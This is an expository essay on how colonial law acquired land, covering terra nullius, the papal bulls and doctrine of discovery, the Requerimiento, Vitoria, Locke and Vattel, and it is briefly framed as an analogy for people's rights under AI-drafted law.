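# Terra nullius, the doctrine of discovery and protectorate treaties: how law took land, and what this suggests about human rights under AI-run law

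## Sovereignty, property and the ways states acquired land

Between the fifteenth century and the early twentieth, European states took control of most of the Americas, Africa, Australia and New Zealand. Soldiers, settlers and epidemics made much of this possible, and lawyers supplied the legal grounds for kings, companies and farmers to own the land. Terra nullius ("land of no one") is land that the law treats as having no owner or no sovereign. Under the doctrine of discovery, the first European state to find a territory gained rights over it that excluded other European states. In a protectorate treaty, a local ruler gave up control of foreign relations in return for protection but formally kept the power to govern the country.

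Writers on artificial intelligence have turned to this history because property law among Europeans stayed secure while Europeans took other people's land, often with the help of the same courts and land offices. If AI systems come to run much of the economy and to draft and enforce much of the law, people will live under rules written by a stronger party. Some of these writers expect people's rights to last under such rules, since AI systems would also have reason to keep property stable. Others read the colonial record as evidence against this.

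### Sovereignty and property

Sovereignty is the authority to govern a territory and make its law. Property is ownership of land or goods. Lawyers often call sovereignty *imperium* and property *dominium*. One party can hold sovereignty over land that another owns. *Territory, Acquisition* (Kohen and Hébié, 2021) gives the example of the Mundat Forest, which is under German sovereignty but owned by France.

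Spain ceded Florida to the United States in a treaty of 22 February 1819. Florida's farmers now owed allegiance to a new government, but they still owned their farms. Juan Percheman, an officer of dragoons, had to go to court to prove his ownership. The Spanish governor had granted him 2,000 acres near the St. John's river in 1815 for helping defend St. Augustine. American land commissioners rejected his claim, writing that nobody had shown them a survey. Percheman petitioned a Florida court and won, and the government appealed to the US Supreme Court in *United States v. Percheman* (1833).

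Percheman won again. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that even a conqueror seldom does more than displace the old sovereign. People's allegiance changes, while "their rights of property, remain undisturbed". A king can cede only what belongs to him, so the Spanish king could not cede land he had already granted away. The treaty contained an article confirming Spanish grants, but Marshall thought the grants would have been just as valid without it.

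The rule is only a default, however. In another Florida case soon afterwards, the US Supreme Court wrote that inhabitants of a conquered or ceded country keep whatever property the conqueror has not ordered taken from them. Under modern Australian law, a change of sovereign also does not by itself end rights to land, but the new sovereign has the power to end them, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *The framework Mabo No 2*. A landowner's security under a new ruler therefore depends a good deal on what that ruler wants.

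### Why colonial law merged the two

Contrary to Marshall's rule, colonial judges in Australia assumed that when the Crown gained sovereignty over a colony, it also came to own the soil. The High Court of Australia refuted this assumption step by step in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the decision that first recognized indigenous land rights in Australian common law.

Justice Gerard Brennan identified several arguments for the Crown's ownership of colonial land. One came from feudal England, where in legal theory everybody holds land "of" the king as supreme lord. Colonial judges applied this theory overseas. But being lord over every landholder does not mean owning all the land, and the legal historian A. W. B. Simpson, whom Brennan quotes, found that medieval English lawyers never thought it did. Other judges had described colonial land as the patrimony of the nation, which the Crown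 held on the nation's behalf, or had relied on the royal prerogative, the powers that belong to the Crown alone. The main argument was that the Crown owned the land because there was "no other proprietor", which is true only if the people already living there owned nothing.

Some judges said openly why the law should reach this result. In a case about land in Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), reported in 1919, the Privy Council, the British Empire's highest court of appeal, reasoned that maintaining the inhabitants' rights would have been "fatally inconsistent with white settlement of the country", and that settlement had been the object of the whole enterprise. So confusion over feudal theory explains only part of the merger, because the colonisers also wanted the land.

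In the Atlantic, sovereignty instead developed from property. Koskenniemi's *Sovereignty, Property and Empire* (2017) describes an English state too weak to expand by itself. The Crown owned only 34 of the 197 ships that sailed against the Spanish Armada in 1588. Men who had grown rich from licensed raids on Spanish shipping founded the East India Company and the North American ventures, and colonial government largely grew out of their holdings. By 1800, on Koskenniemi's account, British sovereign power overseas followed and supplemented claims to private property. International law accommodated such arrangements. In the 1928 arbitration over the island of Palmas, Max Huber counted the acts of the Dutch East India Company as acts of the Dutch state.

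The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1950 that a state that took colonial soil could treat private property there as ownerless, along with public authority. He made an exception for rights connected with the private property of a member of a "civilized" state. On this view, Percheman keeps his land because he was the subject of such a state. Van der Linden (2017) quotes Schmitt's passage at length in *The Acquisition of Africa (1870–1914)*, but her own work on African treaties conflicts with it. She argues that relations between Europeans and Africans did fall under international law and that both sides had reason to think their agreements binding.

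### The recognized ways of acquiring territory

Jurists borrowed their list of ways to acquire territory from the private law of ownership. Kohen and Hébié count five: occupation, cession, conquest, prescription and accretion. Accretion, the build-up of land by a river or the sea, plays no part in this history.

**Occupation** began as a rule about wild animals. The *Institutes* of the emperor Justinian, a sixth-century textbook of Roman law (reprinted in translation by the Ames Foundation's *Glossators*), say that a fish, bird or beast belongs to whoever catches it, because natural reason gives a thing without an owner (*res nullius*) to its first taker. The jurist Gaius had written much the same in the second century (reproduced by Liberty Fund). A hunter who had wounded an animal did not own it until he caught it, since it might still get away, and a caught animal that escaped became ownerless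 again.

Not everything without an owner was open to the first comer. Accursius, the thirteenth-century jurist whose commentary became the standard one, counted six or seven ways in which a thing can be "no one's". The first-taker rule applied to three of them: wild creatures, abandoned goods and treasure that everyone had forgotten, though half the treasure went to the owner of the ground. Sacred objects, an inheritance that the heir had not yet accepted, and a free man also belonged to no one, but nobody could acquire them by taking them. The distinction between "has no owner" and "is available" was thus old and familiar by the time Europeans reached the Americas.

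Sixteenth-century jurists extended the first-taker rule from private property to the law between nations. A state that claimed territory by occupation had to show that the land had no sovereign and that it had taken possession; sighting a coast and sailing on was not enough. Fitzmaurice (2014), in *Beyond "terra nullius"*, calls occupation the most important justification for modern European empires and says lawyers applied it sometimes to property and sometimes to sovereignty, depending on their purposes. The phrase "terra nullius" became the common label only much later. Fitzmaurice also found that many who wrote about occupation did so to deny that Europeans had any right to colonize. The rule could support that argument because it gave newcomers no right to land that others had already taken.

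**Cession** is the transfer of territory by agreement. The receiving state had to show that the agreement was valid and that the ceding party had title to the territory. The United States lost the Palmas case on this second point. It claimed the island under the treaty by which Spain had ceded the Philippines, but Huber held that Spain could not transfer more rights than it had. The requirement was awkward for colonial powers, because a state that relied on cession from a local ruler conceded that the ruler had held sovereignty, which a claim based on occupation denied.

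**Conquest** required victory followed by annexation, and international law no longer accepts it as a source of title. Under English law, though, conquered people could have more legal protection than people whose country the British "settled". William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century authority on the common law, taught that the existing laws of a conquered or ceded country stay in force until the new ruler changes them, except for laws "against the law of God, as in the case of an infidel country". English settlers in an uninhabited country brought English law with them, because there were no local laws to preserve. British courts later classed some inhabited colonies as uninhabited, which denied the people there the default protection of their existing laws.

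**Prescription** is title gained through long possession of land that once belonged to another state. The possessor has to act openly as sovereign, and the other state has to let it happen. International law sets no fixed number of years, and Kohen and Hébié doubt that prescription is an independent source of title. States avoid pleading it because they would be admitting that the land was originally someone else's. Tribunals look instead for signs that the old sovereign acquiesced, as the International Court of Justice did in 2008 when it awarded the islet of Pedra Branca to Singapore over Malaysia. The sultanate of Johor, Malaysia's predecessor there, had held the original title, but in 1953 it wrote that it did not claim ownership, and no protest followed as Singapore acted as sovereign.

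### Natural law and positivism

Whether a people could hold sovereignty or property depended on where law was thought to come from. Natural law is held to bind all peoples by reason, whether or not they agreed to it. Positivism holds that law consists of rules that states make or accept. Van der Linden finds that the positivists who dominated nineteenth-century international law assumed that only rules accepted by states were valid international law, and that consent to a rule always bound a state to it. This left no obvious place for a people that Europeans did not recognize as a state.

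Under natural law, every human had rights. According to *International Law, Consular Law, Colonial Law*, positive international law applied only to Christian nations and countries whose civilization the West respected enough. The test for occupation also changed. Hugo Grotius, John Locke and Emer de Vattel, writing in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, had allowed states to occupy land that nobody was putting to commercial use and nobody owned in the Western sense. Their nineteenth-century successors asked whether the land had a sovereign. The Italian jurist Guido Fusinato defined *territorium nullius* as any territory that was neither part of a state nor under a state's protectorate, whether or not people lived there. A kingdom that farmed its land could have cited this use to contest occupation under the older test, but not under Fusinato's definition if Europeans did not regard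 the kingdom as a state.

Natural law could also justify taking land from indigenous peoples. It favoured farmers over hunters and herders, and Vattel used it to argue that Europeans could cultivate land that its inhabitants had not. The shift to positivism was also incomplete. Few leading jurists gave up natural law entirely, as van der Linden points out, and governments went on signing treaties with African rulers who, in strict doctrine, had no standing to sign them. But positivism made respectable the position of the English jurist John Westlake, who granted that peoples outside the society of states had moral rights against its members but held that nobody had converted these into legal rights.

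### Why a stronger party wanted title

A state with better weapons could take land without any legal theory, and states often did. But defeating a local ruler did not make other European powers accept the claim. In September 1884 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, complained that the British imagined every unoccupied part of Africa lay within their sphere. Two months later he opened the Berlin Conference, where the powers agreed on rules to keep their new claims along the African coast from conflicting. A state that occupied land there had to notify the others so they could object, and had to keep enough local authority to protect existing rights and free trade.

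The United States also had a financial reason to honour Percheman's title. Marshall estimated that it had acquired nearly thirty million acres in Florida, of which Spain had granted about three million to individuals. The Treasury wanted to sell the rest. Marshall explained that Congress had appointed the land commissioners to separate the granted land from the "vacant" land so that the land office could sell safely. Buyers will pay little for a plot that may turn out to have another owner, so honouring Percheman's title helped the government sell the land around it. The Seminole lived on part of the land for sale, and different rules governed their hold on it.

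Settlers took their own law overseas and could use it against their own government. Koskenniemi describes English common lawyers as seeing the protection of property, against the Crown as well as against neighbours, as the law's chief purpose. A colonial government therefore needed a title to land that would withstand the settlers' legal challenges. The courts helped by treating the annexation of territory as an "act of state", which means that English and Australian judges do not examine whether the sovereign acquired the land lawfully and decide only what follows from the acquisition in domestic law. The High Court of Australia kept to this doctrine even in 1992, when it recognized the land rights of the Meriam people of the Murray Islands. Brennan doubted that the islands had ever been without a sovereign, since the islanders were devoted gardeners and had a government of sorts, but he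 still held that the court could not question the Crown's sovereignty over the islands.

### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1452 | Pope Nicholas V authorizes the king of Portugal to conquer non-Christian peoples and enslave them |
| 1493 | Pope Alexander VI grants Spain lands west of a line in the Atlantic |
| 1539 | Francisco de Vitoria lectures at Salamanca on whether Spain has any title to the Americas |
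| 1788 | Britain founds the colony of New South Wales |
| 1823 | The US Supreme Court reduces Native nations' title to a right of occupancy |
| 1840 | Māori chiefs and the British Crown sign the Treaty of Waitangi |
| 1865 | The Native Lands Act gives New Zealand a standing Native Land Court |
| 1881 | France puts the *indigénat*, a separate penal regime for colonial subjects, into statute in Algeria |
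| 1884–85 | The Berlin Conference sets terms for new claims on the African coast |
| 1889 | The Privy Council describes New South Wales as "practically unoccupied" when Britain annexed it |
| 1945 | The UN Charter forbids the use of force against a state's territory |
| 1960 | The UN General Assembly calls for independence for colonial countries |
| 1975 | The International Court of Justice finds that Western Sahara was not terra nullius when Spain colonized it in 1884 |
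| 1992 | The High Court of Australia recognizes native title |
| 2007 | The UN General Assembly adopts the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples |
| 2023 | The Vatican repudiates the doctrine of discovery |

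## Papal grants, discovery and Vitoria's objections

A fifteenth-century king who wanted other Christian kings to respect his overseas claims could ask the pope for a bull, a formal letter with a lead seal. Portuguese sailors took captives in West Africa without waiting for one. In 1441 Antam Gonçalvez, a young captain who had gone there for seal skins and oil, kidnapped two Berbers at Cap Blanc. The captives bargained for their freedom by promising him ten slaves, according to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Pope Nicolas V and the Portuguese Slave Trade*.

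### What the popes granted

Eleven years later, in *Dum Diversas* (1452), Pope Nicholas V authorized King Afonso V of Portugal to "invade, search out, capture, and subjugate" Muslims, pagans and other enemies of Christ wherever they lived. The grant, quoted in translation in the Searchable Museum's *Colonization, Captivity, and Catholic Authority*, also let Afonso take their kingdoms and property and hold the people in perpetual servitude. In *Romanus Pontifex* (1455) Nicholas repeated the grant and reserved the African slave trade to Portugal. Churchmen defended all this as a way to convert pagans.

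Nicholas treated Africa as already owned. He described the goods Afonso could take as "held and possessed" by the people there, who could lose them because they were enemies of the faith. In later legal terms, this was a licence for conquest, and it covered private property as well as kingdoms.

More bulls followed as the voyages went further. In 1456 Calixtus III extended Portugal's right of conquest "as far as the Indies" and threatened challengers with excommunication. Castile fought Portugal in the 1470s, sent fleets to raid the Cape Verde Islands, and then recognized Portugal's West African interests in the Treaty of Alcáçovas (1479). Two years later Sixtus IV confirmed Portugal's Atlantic islands and its future discoveries in the ocean. The historian William Henry Scott, quoted in Modrow and Smith's *The Papal Bull Inter Caetera of May 4, 1493*, concludes that Ferdinand broke his oath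 and defied excommunication when he sent Columbus into those waters.

Ferdinand and Isabella needed a new bull quickly because Columbus had landed near Lisbon on his way home and told the Portuguese king what he had found. Pope Alexander VI, a Spaniard, issued *Inter caetera* in two versions dated 3 and 4 May 1493, though Modrow and Smith think he wrote the second months after its date. The 4 May version added a line from pole to pole, a hundred leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde. Alexander gave the rulers of Castile and their heirs all lands found or still to be found beyond that line, with "full and free power, authority, and jurisdiction of every kind". He excluded any land that a Christian ruler had actually possessed by Christmas 1492.

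Alexander knew that people lived there. He had heard that they were peaceful, went unclothed and believed in one creator, and he granted their "dominions, cities, camps, places, and villages" along with the land. In return, the monarchs had to send learned and God-fearing men to teach them the Catholic faith, but he set no specific penalty for neglecting this duty. The bull's one definite sanction was automatic excommunication for anyone who sailed there without Castile's permission, even if only to trade.

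The bull gave Portugal nothing, and the Portuguese court protested. The two crowns negotiated at Tordesillas without waiting for a more favourable bull, and signed a treaty on 7 June 1494. It moved the line 270 leagues further west and measured it from the Cape Verde Islands alone, according to the Habele Institute's introduction to the text. As a result, Portugal later gained the eastern part of Brazil, which neither crown had yet claimed. No pope confirmed the change until 1506.

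### Discovery as a rule among rivals

Henry VII of England had no part in this division. On 5 March 1496 he gave the Venetian navigator John Cabot and his sons letters patent, a public grant of rights, to seek out lands of "heathens and infidels" that were "unknown to all Christians". The full text, in the University of Bristol's *First Letters Patent granted by Henry VII to John Cabot*, is mostly a business contract. Cabot could take five ships at his own expense, raise the king's banner in any town, castle or island he found, and "conquer, occupy and possess" whatever he could. He would hold these places as the king's vassal, while the Crown acquired "dominion, title and jurisdiction". Henry would take a fifth of the net profit. Other English subjects who visited without Cabot's licence would lose their ships and cargo.

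Henry's patent mentioned neither the pope nor any duty to convert anyone. But it limited Cabot to lands "unknown to all Christians", which kept him away from Spanish and Portuguese discoveries, as Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *1496 Cabot Patent* explains. It also covered the eastern, western and northern seas but not the southern. Henry ignored Alexander's gift of everything beyond the line, yet he accepted that a Christian ruler's earlier discovery excluded other Christians. Alexander had protected the same interest by making an exception for lands that Christian princes already held.

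Under the doctrine of discovery, if Cabot had come upon a fishing village in Newfoundland, a Castilian captain should then have kept away. The doctrine did not settle whether the villagers owned their houses and fishing grounds. To get those, Cabot would still have had to conquer the village, buy it, or persuade the people to submit. A ruler could therefore regard the inhabitants as full owners and still insist on the rule against his rivals. But the rule could harm the villagers, because it was meant to leave them only one European power to trade or ally with. American judges later went further and held that discovery itself limited Native ownership.

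Rival powers obeyed the rule when it suited them. Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas* retells the story that Francis I of France asked to see the clause in "Adam's will" that excluded him from a share. French and English crews had been raiding and trading in Portugal's part of Africa since the late fifteenth century.

### The Requerimiento

Spain could cite a papal grant against Portugal's claims, but the grant gave the people of the Caribbean no reason to obey a king they had never heard of. In 1513 the Castilian jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios drafted the *Requerimiento*, or "requirement", for Spanish captains to read aloud before they attacked. It sets out this procedure in the translation published as the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *El Requerimiento*:

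1. The captain stated the Crown's claim. God had put Saint Peter and the later popes in charge of the whole human race, and one of those popes had donated these islands and the mainland to the rulers of Castile. The listeners could see the documents if they wished.
2. He required them to acknowledge the Church as ruler of the world and the Spanish monarchs as their own lords, and to let priests preach.
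3. He told them to take whatever time they needed to understand this and deliberate.
4. He promised that if they agreed they would keep their wives, children and lands "free without servitude", and that nobody would force them to become Christians.
5. He threatened that if they refused, or delayed "maliciously", the Spaniards would make war on them, enslave them and take their goods.
6. He declared that the resulting deaths and losses would be their own fault, and neither the Crown's nor the soldiers'.
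7. He asked a notary to certify in writing that he had said all this, and asked the others present to witness it.

The reasoning is circular because it assumes that the donation had already made the listeners Spanish subjects. Anyone who refused was therefore a disobedient vassal, and the captain could present his attack as punishment. But Palacios Rubios accepted that the land had owners. On his theory the pope had transferred sovereignty, and the inhabitants kept their property unless they lost it as a penalty for disobedience. A captain who wanted the land therefore had a reason to hope they would refuse.

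Captains read the Requerimiento in Spanish, sometimes to sleeping villages and often out of earshot, according to the introduction to Palacios Rubios in *Documents of Colonization*. The College of Western Idaho's *The Requerimiento* describes some reading it outside villages with nobody in sight, or to the backs of people walking away. The paperwork was still valid, because the notary certified only that the captain had read the text, not that the listeners had understood it. Bartolomé de las Casas, a colonist who became a Dominican friar and spent decades denouncing the conquest, wrote that he did not know whether to laugh or cry at it.

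### How much the bulls mattered

The bulls led to almost no conquest in West Africa. According to the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative, no European state was willing or able to send an army there until Portugal colonized Angola more than a century later. People on the Upper Guinea coast fought off raiders, and killed the slaver Nuno Tristão and most of his crew not long after 1441. Portuguese trading posts on the mainland therefore depended on good relations with their neighbours, and merchants bought slaves in existing markets. The bulls had little more force between Christian kings. In Scott's view, Sixtus IV in 1481 merely granted what "naval artillery" had already decided, and the line of 1493 lasted thirteen months before the parties moved it.

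Some churchmen have denied that the bulls expressed Catholic teaching. Archbishop Charles Chaput called them "political documents" in a conversation reported in the Berkley Center's *What Fifteenth-Century Papal Bulls Can Teach Us About Indigenous Identity*, and the Vatican took a similar position in 2023. The essay accepts the label but argues that it makes matters worse, because the bulls' political aim was to dominate non-Christian nations.

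The bulls mattered more as a source of legal argument than as commands. The Requerimiento was based on Alexander's donation. Nicholas's permission to enslave covered merchants who bought captives as well as those who seized them. Africans could occasionally use the same framework themselves. In the 1520s, the Christian king of Kongo invoked his religion when he pressed Portugal to limit the slave trade from his country.

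The papacy also contradicted itself. In *Sublimis Deus* (1537), Paul III declared that the Indians and other peoples should "freely and legitimately" enjoy their liberty and property, and that any enslavement of them was void, but he did not revoke *Inter caetera*. The next year, after Emperor Charles V objected, he withdrew a companion letter that had threatened enslavers with excommunication.

### Vitoria's case that the Indians were owners

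Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who held the senior chair of theology at Salamanca, wrote his lecture *De Indis* (*On the American Indians*) for the academic year 1537–38 and delivered it in January 1539. He asked by what right Spain ruled the Indians. He first addressed the objection that the matter was closed, since devout monarchs had surely looked into it and rulers who had to trace every title back to its origin "could not keep anything they had discovered". Vitoria replied that reports of massacres, of plundered innocents and of princes stripped of their rule gave enough reason for doubt. He added that lawyers could not settle the question alone, because the Indians had not been subject to Spain's human law. The question therefore fell under divine law, which was a matter for theologians.

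In *The First Relectio*, the older English translation, Vitoria starts his argument about ownership from possession. The Indians had held their goods in peace before the Spaniards came, both as private owners and as political communities. So they "must be treated as owners", and whoever wanted to disturb them had to show cause. Vitoria could think of only four possible causes, which were that the Indians were sinners, were unbelievers, were insane or lacked reason.

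Vitoria argued that sin did not disqualify the Indians from owning property. The English reformer John Wycliffe had taught that nobody in mortal sin could be a true owner, and the Council of Constance had condemned him for it. A Spaniard who used this argument against the Indians would be repeating a heresy and endangering the title of every sinful landowner in Spain. Unbelief did not disqualify them either, because ownership comes from natural or human law, and unbelievers remain subject to both. Taking their goods merely because they lacked the faith was theft. Heretics did forfeit their property, but Vitoria found that the treasury could not seize even theirs until a court had condemned them, and no court had condemned the Indians.

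The remaining argument against Indian ownership was that the Indians lacked reason. Vitoria held that children own property before they can reason, because they can suffer a wrong, and he thought that the insane could too. He did not need this point for the Indians, who plainly had the use of reason because they had cities, marriage, magistrates, laws, workshops and trade. If they seemed slow, he blamed their upbringing, and remarked that Spain had peasants who seemed little better than animals. The remaining authority for denying their ownership was Aristotle, who had called some people slaves by nature. Vitoria took him to mean that such people would benefit from being governed by the wise, which gave the wise no right to seize their property.

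Vitoria concluded that before the Spaniards arrived, the Indians had been true owners in both private and public law, just as Christians were. The public-law claim covered the authority of their princes. Pagden (2006) argues in *Las bases ideológicas de la disputa sobre el dominium y los derechos* that Vitoria and his successors found no reason in natural law to doubt that the Indians fully and lawfully possessed their lands.

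### The titles he rejected

If the Indians were owners and had lawful rulers, Spain needed a reason to displace them. Vitoria examined the reasons Spaniards gave.

Charles V was Holy Roman Emperor, and some lawyers called the emperor lord of the whole world. Vitoria found no natural, divine or human law that made him so. Even on the lawyers' theory, he added, the emperor had jurisdiction over the world but did not own it, so he could not give away other people's towns and estates. Vitoria here used the distinction between sovereignty and property to protect the weaker side.

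Vitoria next rejected the papal grant. He argued that the pope is not the temporal ruler of the world and could not give that power away even if he had it. In his view, the pope has authority over worldly affairs only where spiritual ends require it, and has no spiritual authority over people who never joined the Church. The Indians could therefore refuse to recognize the pope without giving anyone a just cause for war. If he is right, the Requerimiento's argument fails, because it starts from the claim that the pope has authority over all people.

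Vitoria dealt with discovery in only a few lines. He argued that the Roman first-taker rule did not apply because the Indians' lands and goods had owners. Discovery by itself, he said, gave Spain no more right over the Indians than they would have had over Spain if they had discovered it.

Vitoria also denied that Spain could make war on the Indians for rejecting Christianity. He argued that they did not have to believe in it just because it had been announced to them. He had heard of many crimes by the Spaniards, but of no miracles or saintly lives that might have persuaded the Indians. He also rejected their supposed consent to Spanish rule, because they had given it out of fear to armed strangers, without understanding what the strangers wanted. They also already had their own rulers, whom they could not replace without good reason.

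### The titles he accepted

After raising these objections, Vitoria listed seven grounds on which Spain might still have lawfully come to rule the Indians, and an eighth about which he was undecided.

The most important was what he called natural society and fellowship. Strangers may travel to any country and stay there if they do no harm, because the division of the earth among peoples never abolished the original freedom to move about it. They may also trade, importing goods the country lacks and exporting its gold and silver. Where a country lets some strangers dig for gold on common land or fish for pearls, Spaniards may too. Vitoria derived these rights from the law of nations (*ius gentium*), the rules that natural reason had established among all peoples.

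Vitoria allowed force in stages. If the Indians kept the Spaniards out, the Spaniards first had to reason with them and show that they came in peace. If the Indians attacked anyway, the Spaniards could defend themselves and build forts. Vitoria warned them to do as little damage as possible, because the Indians might reasonably fear well-armed strangers, and this fear made them innocent even though they were in the wrong. If the Spaniards could find no other way to be safe, they could occupy towns. If the Indians still remained hostile, the Spaniards could treat them as treacherous enemies, taking their goods, making captives and replacing their rulers.

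Most of the other grounds concerned religion or rescue. Christians had a right to preach and could fight anyone who forcibly stopped them, but not people who listened and chose not to convert. Spain could protect converts from rulers who tried to force them back to their old worship, and once a large part of a people had converted, the pope could give them a Christian prince. Spain could also save innocent people from human sacrifice and govern Indians who freely and genuinely chose Spanish rule. It could join an Indian ally's just war, as it had joined the Tlaxcalans against the Aztecs. The doubtful ground was that the Indians might be unfit to govern themselves. Vitoria neither affirmed nor condemned this ground, but said that any such rule would have to be for the Indians' benefit and not for Spanish profit.

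Vitoria ended by asking what would happen if all these titles failed. He thought the king need not lose his revenue, since trade could continue and the Crown could tax it. The Portuguese earned a great deal from similar peoples without ruling them. This was true of West Africa, where they lacked the armies to do anything else. But Vitoria also held that the king could not lawfully give up the administration altogether, because so many Indians had converted.

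### Whether the right to travel and trade was reciprocal

As Vitoria stated it, the right belonged to everyone. He gave a European example: the French could not lawfully stop Spaniards from travelling or living in France, nor could Spaniards stop the French from doing so in Spain. By the same reasoning, a merchant from Mexico could have demanded entry to Seville, although Vitoria did not work through that case and no Mexican had a ship that could cross the Atlantic.

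The right was less equal in its details. Only Christians had a right to preach their religion, so the Indians could not insist on sending priests to Spain. Vitoria also allowed the pope to reserve preaching in the Indies, and even trade, to the Spaniards if this would help spread the faith and prevent quarrels among Christians. The Indians would then have to admit Spanish merchants, but Spain could keep French merchants out. Alexander's bull had imposed such a ban in 1493. Vitoria denied that the bull transferred sovereignty, but his argument still allowed it to serve as a grant of a trade monopoly.

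Some of Vitoria's fellow Dominicans saw the difficulty. Melchor Cano, who succeeded him in his chair, observed that the Spaniards had gone to the Indies as conquerors, and that nobody would call Alexander the Great a traveller. Domingo de Soto, Vitoria's colleague at Salamanca, denied that strangers had a right to take a country's gold without its people's consent, any more than the French had a right to take Spain's. Vitoria himself limited the right to strangers who did no harm, and the massacres he mentioned at the start of the lecture suggest that few Spanish expeditions met this condition.

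### Anghie's reading and its critics

For much of the twentieth century Vitoria's admirers, led by the American jurist James Brown Scott, honoured him as a founder of international law and a defender of the Indians. Anghie (1996), in *Francisco de Vitoria and the Colonial Origins of International Law*, challenged this view. He argued that Vitoria replaced the authority of the pope and the emperor with a universal law of nations, which bound the Indians because they were rational. This law gave Spaniards the right to travel, trade and preach, as they already wanted to do. Ordinary resistance to these activities broke this law and Spain could answer it with war, so Vitoria's finding that the Indians had reason exposed them to conquest.

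A column in ICT, a Native American news outlet, develops the religious side of Anghie's argument. According to the column, Vitoria held that Spaniards could not take anything from the Indians for being heathens but could fight them for resisting missionaries, so he accepted under the law of nations the same argument he had rejected under divine law. This slightly overstates the case, because Vitoria protected Indians who allowed the preaching and remained heathens. But the column is right about those who did not want missionaries in their country at all.

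There is good evidence that Vitoria meant to criticize the conquest. In 1534 he wrote to a fellow friar that the news from Peru froze his blood, and that he could not see how the war there was just. Charles V evidently did not think *De Indis* served the Crown. In November 1539 he ordered the prior of Vitoria's convent to stop the friars from discussing Spain's title to the Indies and to collect their writings on it.

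But later lawyers could use Vitoria's argument in ways he did not intend. Historians have accused Anghie of reading Vitoria, a sixteenth-century theologian, in the light of later empires. Orford (2012), in *The Past as Law or History*, replies that historians try to keep concepts in their own time, whereas international lawyers have to study how concepts move between periods, because a past text may be a source of present obligations. Koskenniemi, in *Vitoria and Us*, adds that historians who put a text "in context" have to choose the context, and that their choice reflects political and legal preferences. There are now so many rival histories that Boast, in *The "Spanish" Origins of International Human Rights Law*, sorts them into categories before he judges them.

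Anghie seems right about the structure of the argument. Vitoria's premises ruled out taking Indian land on the basis of a papal grant, but they allowed taking it after a war over access, and the side that wanted access would usually be the one to judge whether the other had wrongly refused it. Vitoria's safeguards were real, but they depended on the restraint of armed men far from any court. A lawyer could also admire Vitoria and still support empire. *Defending Empire*, a study of the Salamanca theologians, quotes the British jurist Sir Travers Twiss praising the courage of Vitoria and Soto in vindicating "the right of the oppressed". Twiss also took a salary to champion King Leopold II's occupation of the Congo.

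### Valladolid

In 1535, before Vitoria lectured on Spain's title, Soto asked by what right Spain held its overseas empire and answered that he did not know. In 1550 he sat on a panel of theologians and jurists that Charles V summoned to Valladolid to consider how Spain could lawfully make further conquests. Charles had ordered new expeditions to stop while the panel deliberated.

Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar and royal chronicler who had never been to the Americas, argued for war. He said that the Indians were barbarians naturally suited to being ruled by others, that they deserved punishment for idolatry and human sacrifice, that war would save the victims of sacrifice, and that conquest would make conversion easier. Las Casas answered by reading aloud from a manuscript for several days. He denied that whole peoples with cities and laws could be natural slaves in Aristotle's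 sense. He also said that Spain had no jurisdiction to punish idolatry outside its territory, that a war would kill far more innocent people than the sacrifices did, and that conversion had to come by persuasion. Soto summarized both cases for the other judges.

The panel never published a verdict. Sepúlveda could not get permission in Spain to print his book on the subject, and Las Casas printed his account of the atrocities in 1552 without a licence. The expeditions resumed. In 1573 Philip II issued new ordinances for them, ordering his officials to use the word "pacification" instead of "conquest".

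## Terra nullius and the treatment of Australia as unowned land

Vitoria counted the Indians of Spanish America as owners, and could point to their cities, magistrates and workshops. English colonists who reached New England in the next century found villagers who farmed for part of the year and hunted across large forests. In 1629 John Winthrop, soon to govern Massachusetts Bay, argued that these people enclosed no land and kept no cattle to improve it, so colonists who left them enough for their needs could lawfully take the rest. Sixty years later John Locke published a theory of property that supported this conclusion.

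### Locke on labour and waste

Locke argued in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that God gave the earth to mankind in common, but that each person owns his own body and therefore his labour. Whoever mixes his labour with something from the common makes it his, as long as he leaves "enough, and as good" for others and lets nothing spoil. One of Locke's examples is an Indian who owns the deer he has killed. A person needs nobody's consent to enclose land, but he owns only as much as he tills, plants, improves and can use the produce of, so the Indian does not own the forest where he hunts.

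Locke supported this by estimating that a thousand acres of uncultivated America gave their inhabitants no more than ten good acres gave a farmer in Devonshire. He valued the yearly produce of an acre of English wheat at £5, and that of an equally fertile American acre at perhaps less than a penny. Since farmers needed so much less land, he argued, a family could settle in the "vacant places of America" without giving anyone reason to complain.

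The figures also weaken his argument. If hunters get from a thousand acres what a farmer gets from ten, they need the thousand. If colonists take nine hundred, the hunters have enough left only if they become farmers.

Locke judged common land in England differently. He wrote that nobody could enclose an English common without the other commoners' consent, because the commoners held it by compact under the law of the land. He did not ask whether Indian villages had compacts about their hunting grounds. He also thought that people who used money had agreed to let owners hold more land than those owners could use, an argument that protected large English estates.

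Scholars disagree about whether Locke meant to justify taking Indian land, and about how many colonial officials relied on him. In his chapter on conquest, he denied that even a just conqueror could take the estates of the defeated, and admitted that this would seem a strange doctrine because conquerors commonly did the opposite. But that rule protects only owners, and his chapter on property makes it hard for hunters to qualify as owners of the land they hunt on.

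### Stages of society and Vattel's duty to cultivate

Eighteenth-century writers developed Locke's contrast into a history of mankind. Adam Smith taught students at Glasgow in the 1760s that societies pass through four stages, living first by hunting, then by herding, then by farming and finally by commerce. In his account, hunters own little beyond what they hold in their hands, herders own animals, and private property in land becomes common only with farming. Smith was describing how property developed, and he did not argue that anyone could take a hunter's country. But an official who accepted his theory and read that a distant people did not farm could conclude that they had no land to sell.

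In *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that nations have a duty to cultivate the earth, because hunting, fishing and wild fruit could not feed a tenth of the people then alive. In his view, peoples who wandered over "immense regions" had no "true and legal possession" of them. They could keep only as much land as they needed or could settle and cultivate, and Europeans, "too closely pent up at home", could establish colonies on the rest.

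This permission covered much less than Britain later took in Australia. Vattel allowed newcomers to settle parts of a thinly peopled country if they left its inhabitants enough. He held that a state could claim only the empty land it really occupied, and he dismissed the monuments that navigators left on beaches as an "empty ceremony". He also praised the New England Puritans and William Penn, the Quaker founder of Pennsylvania, for buying land from the Indians although they already had royal charters.

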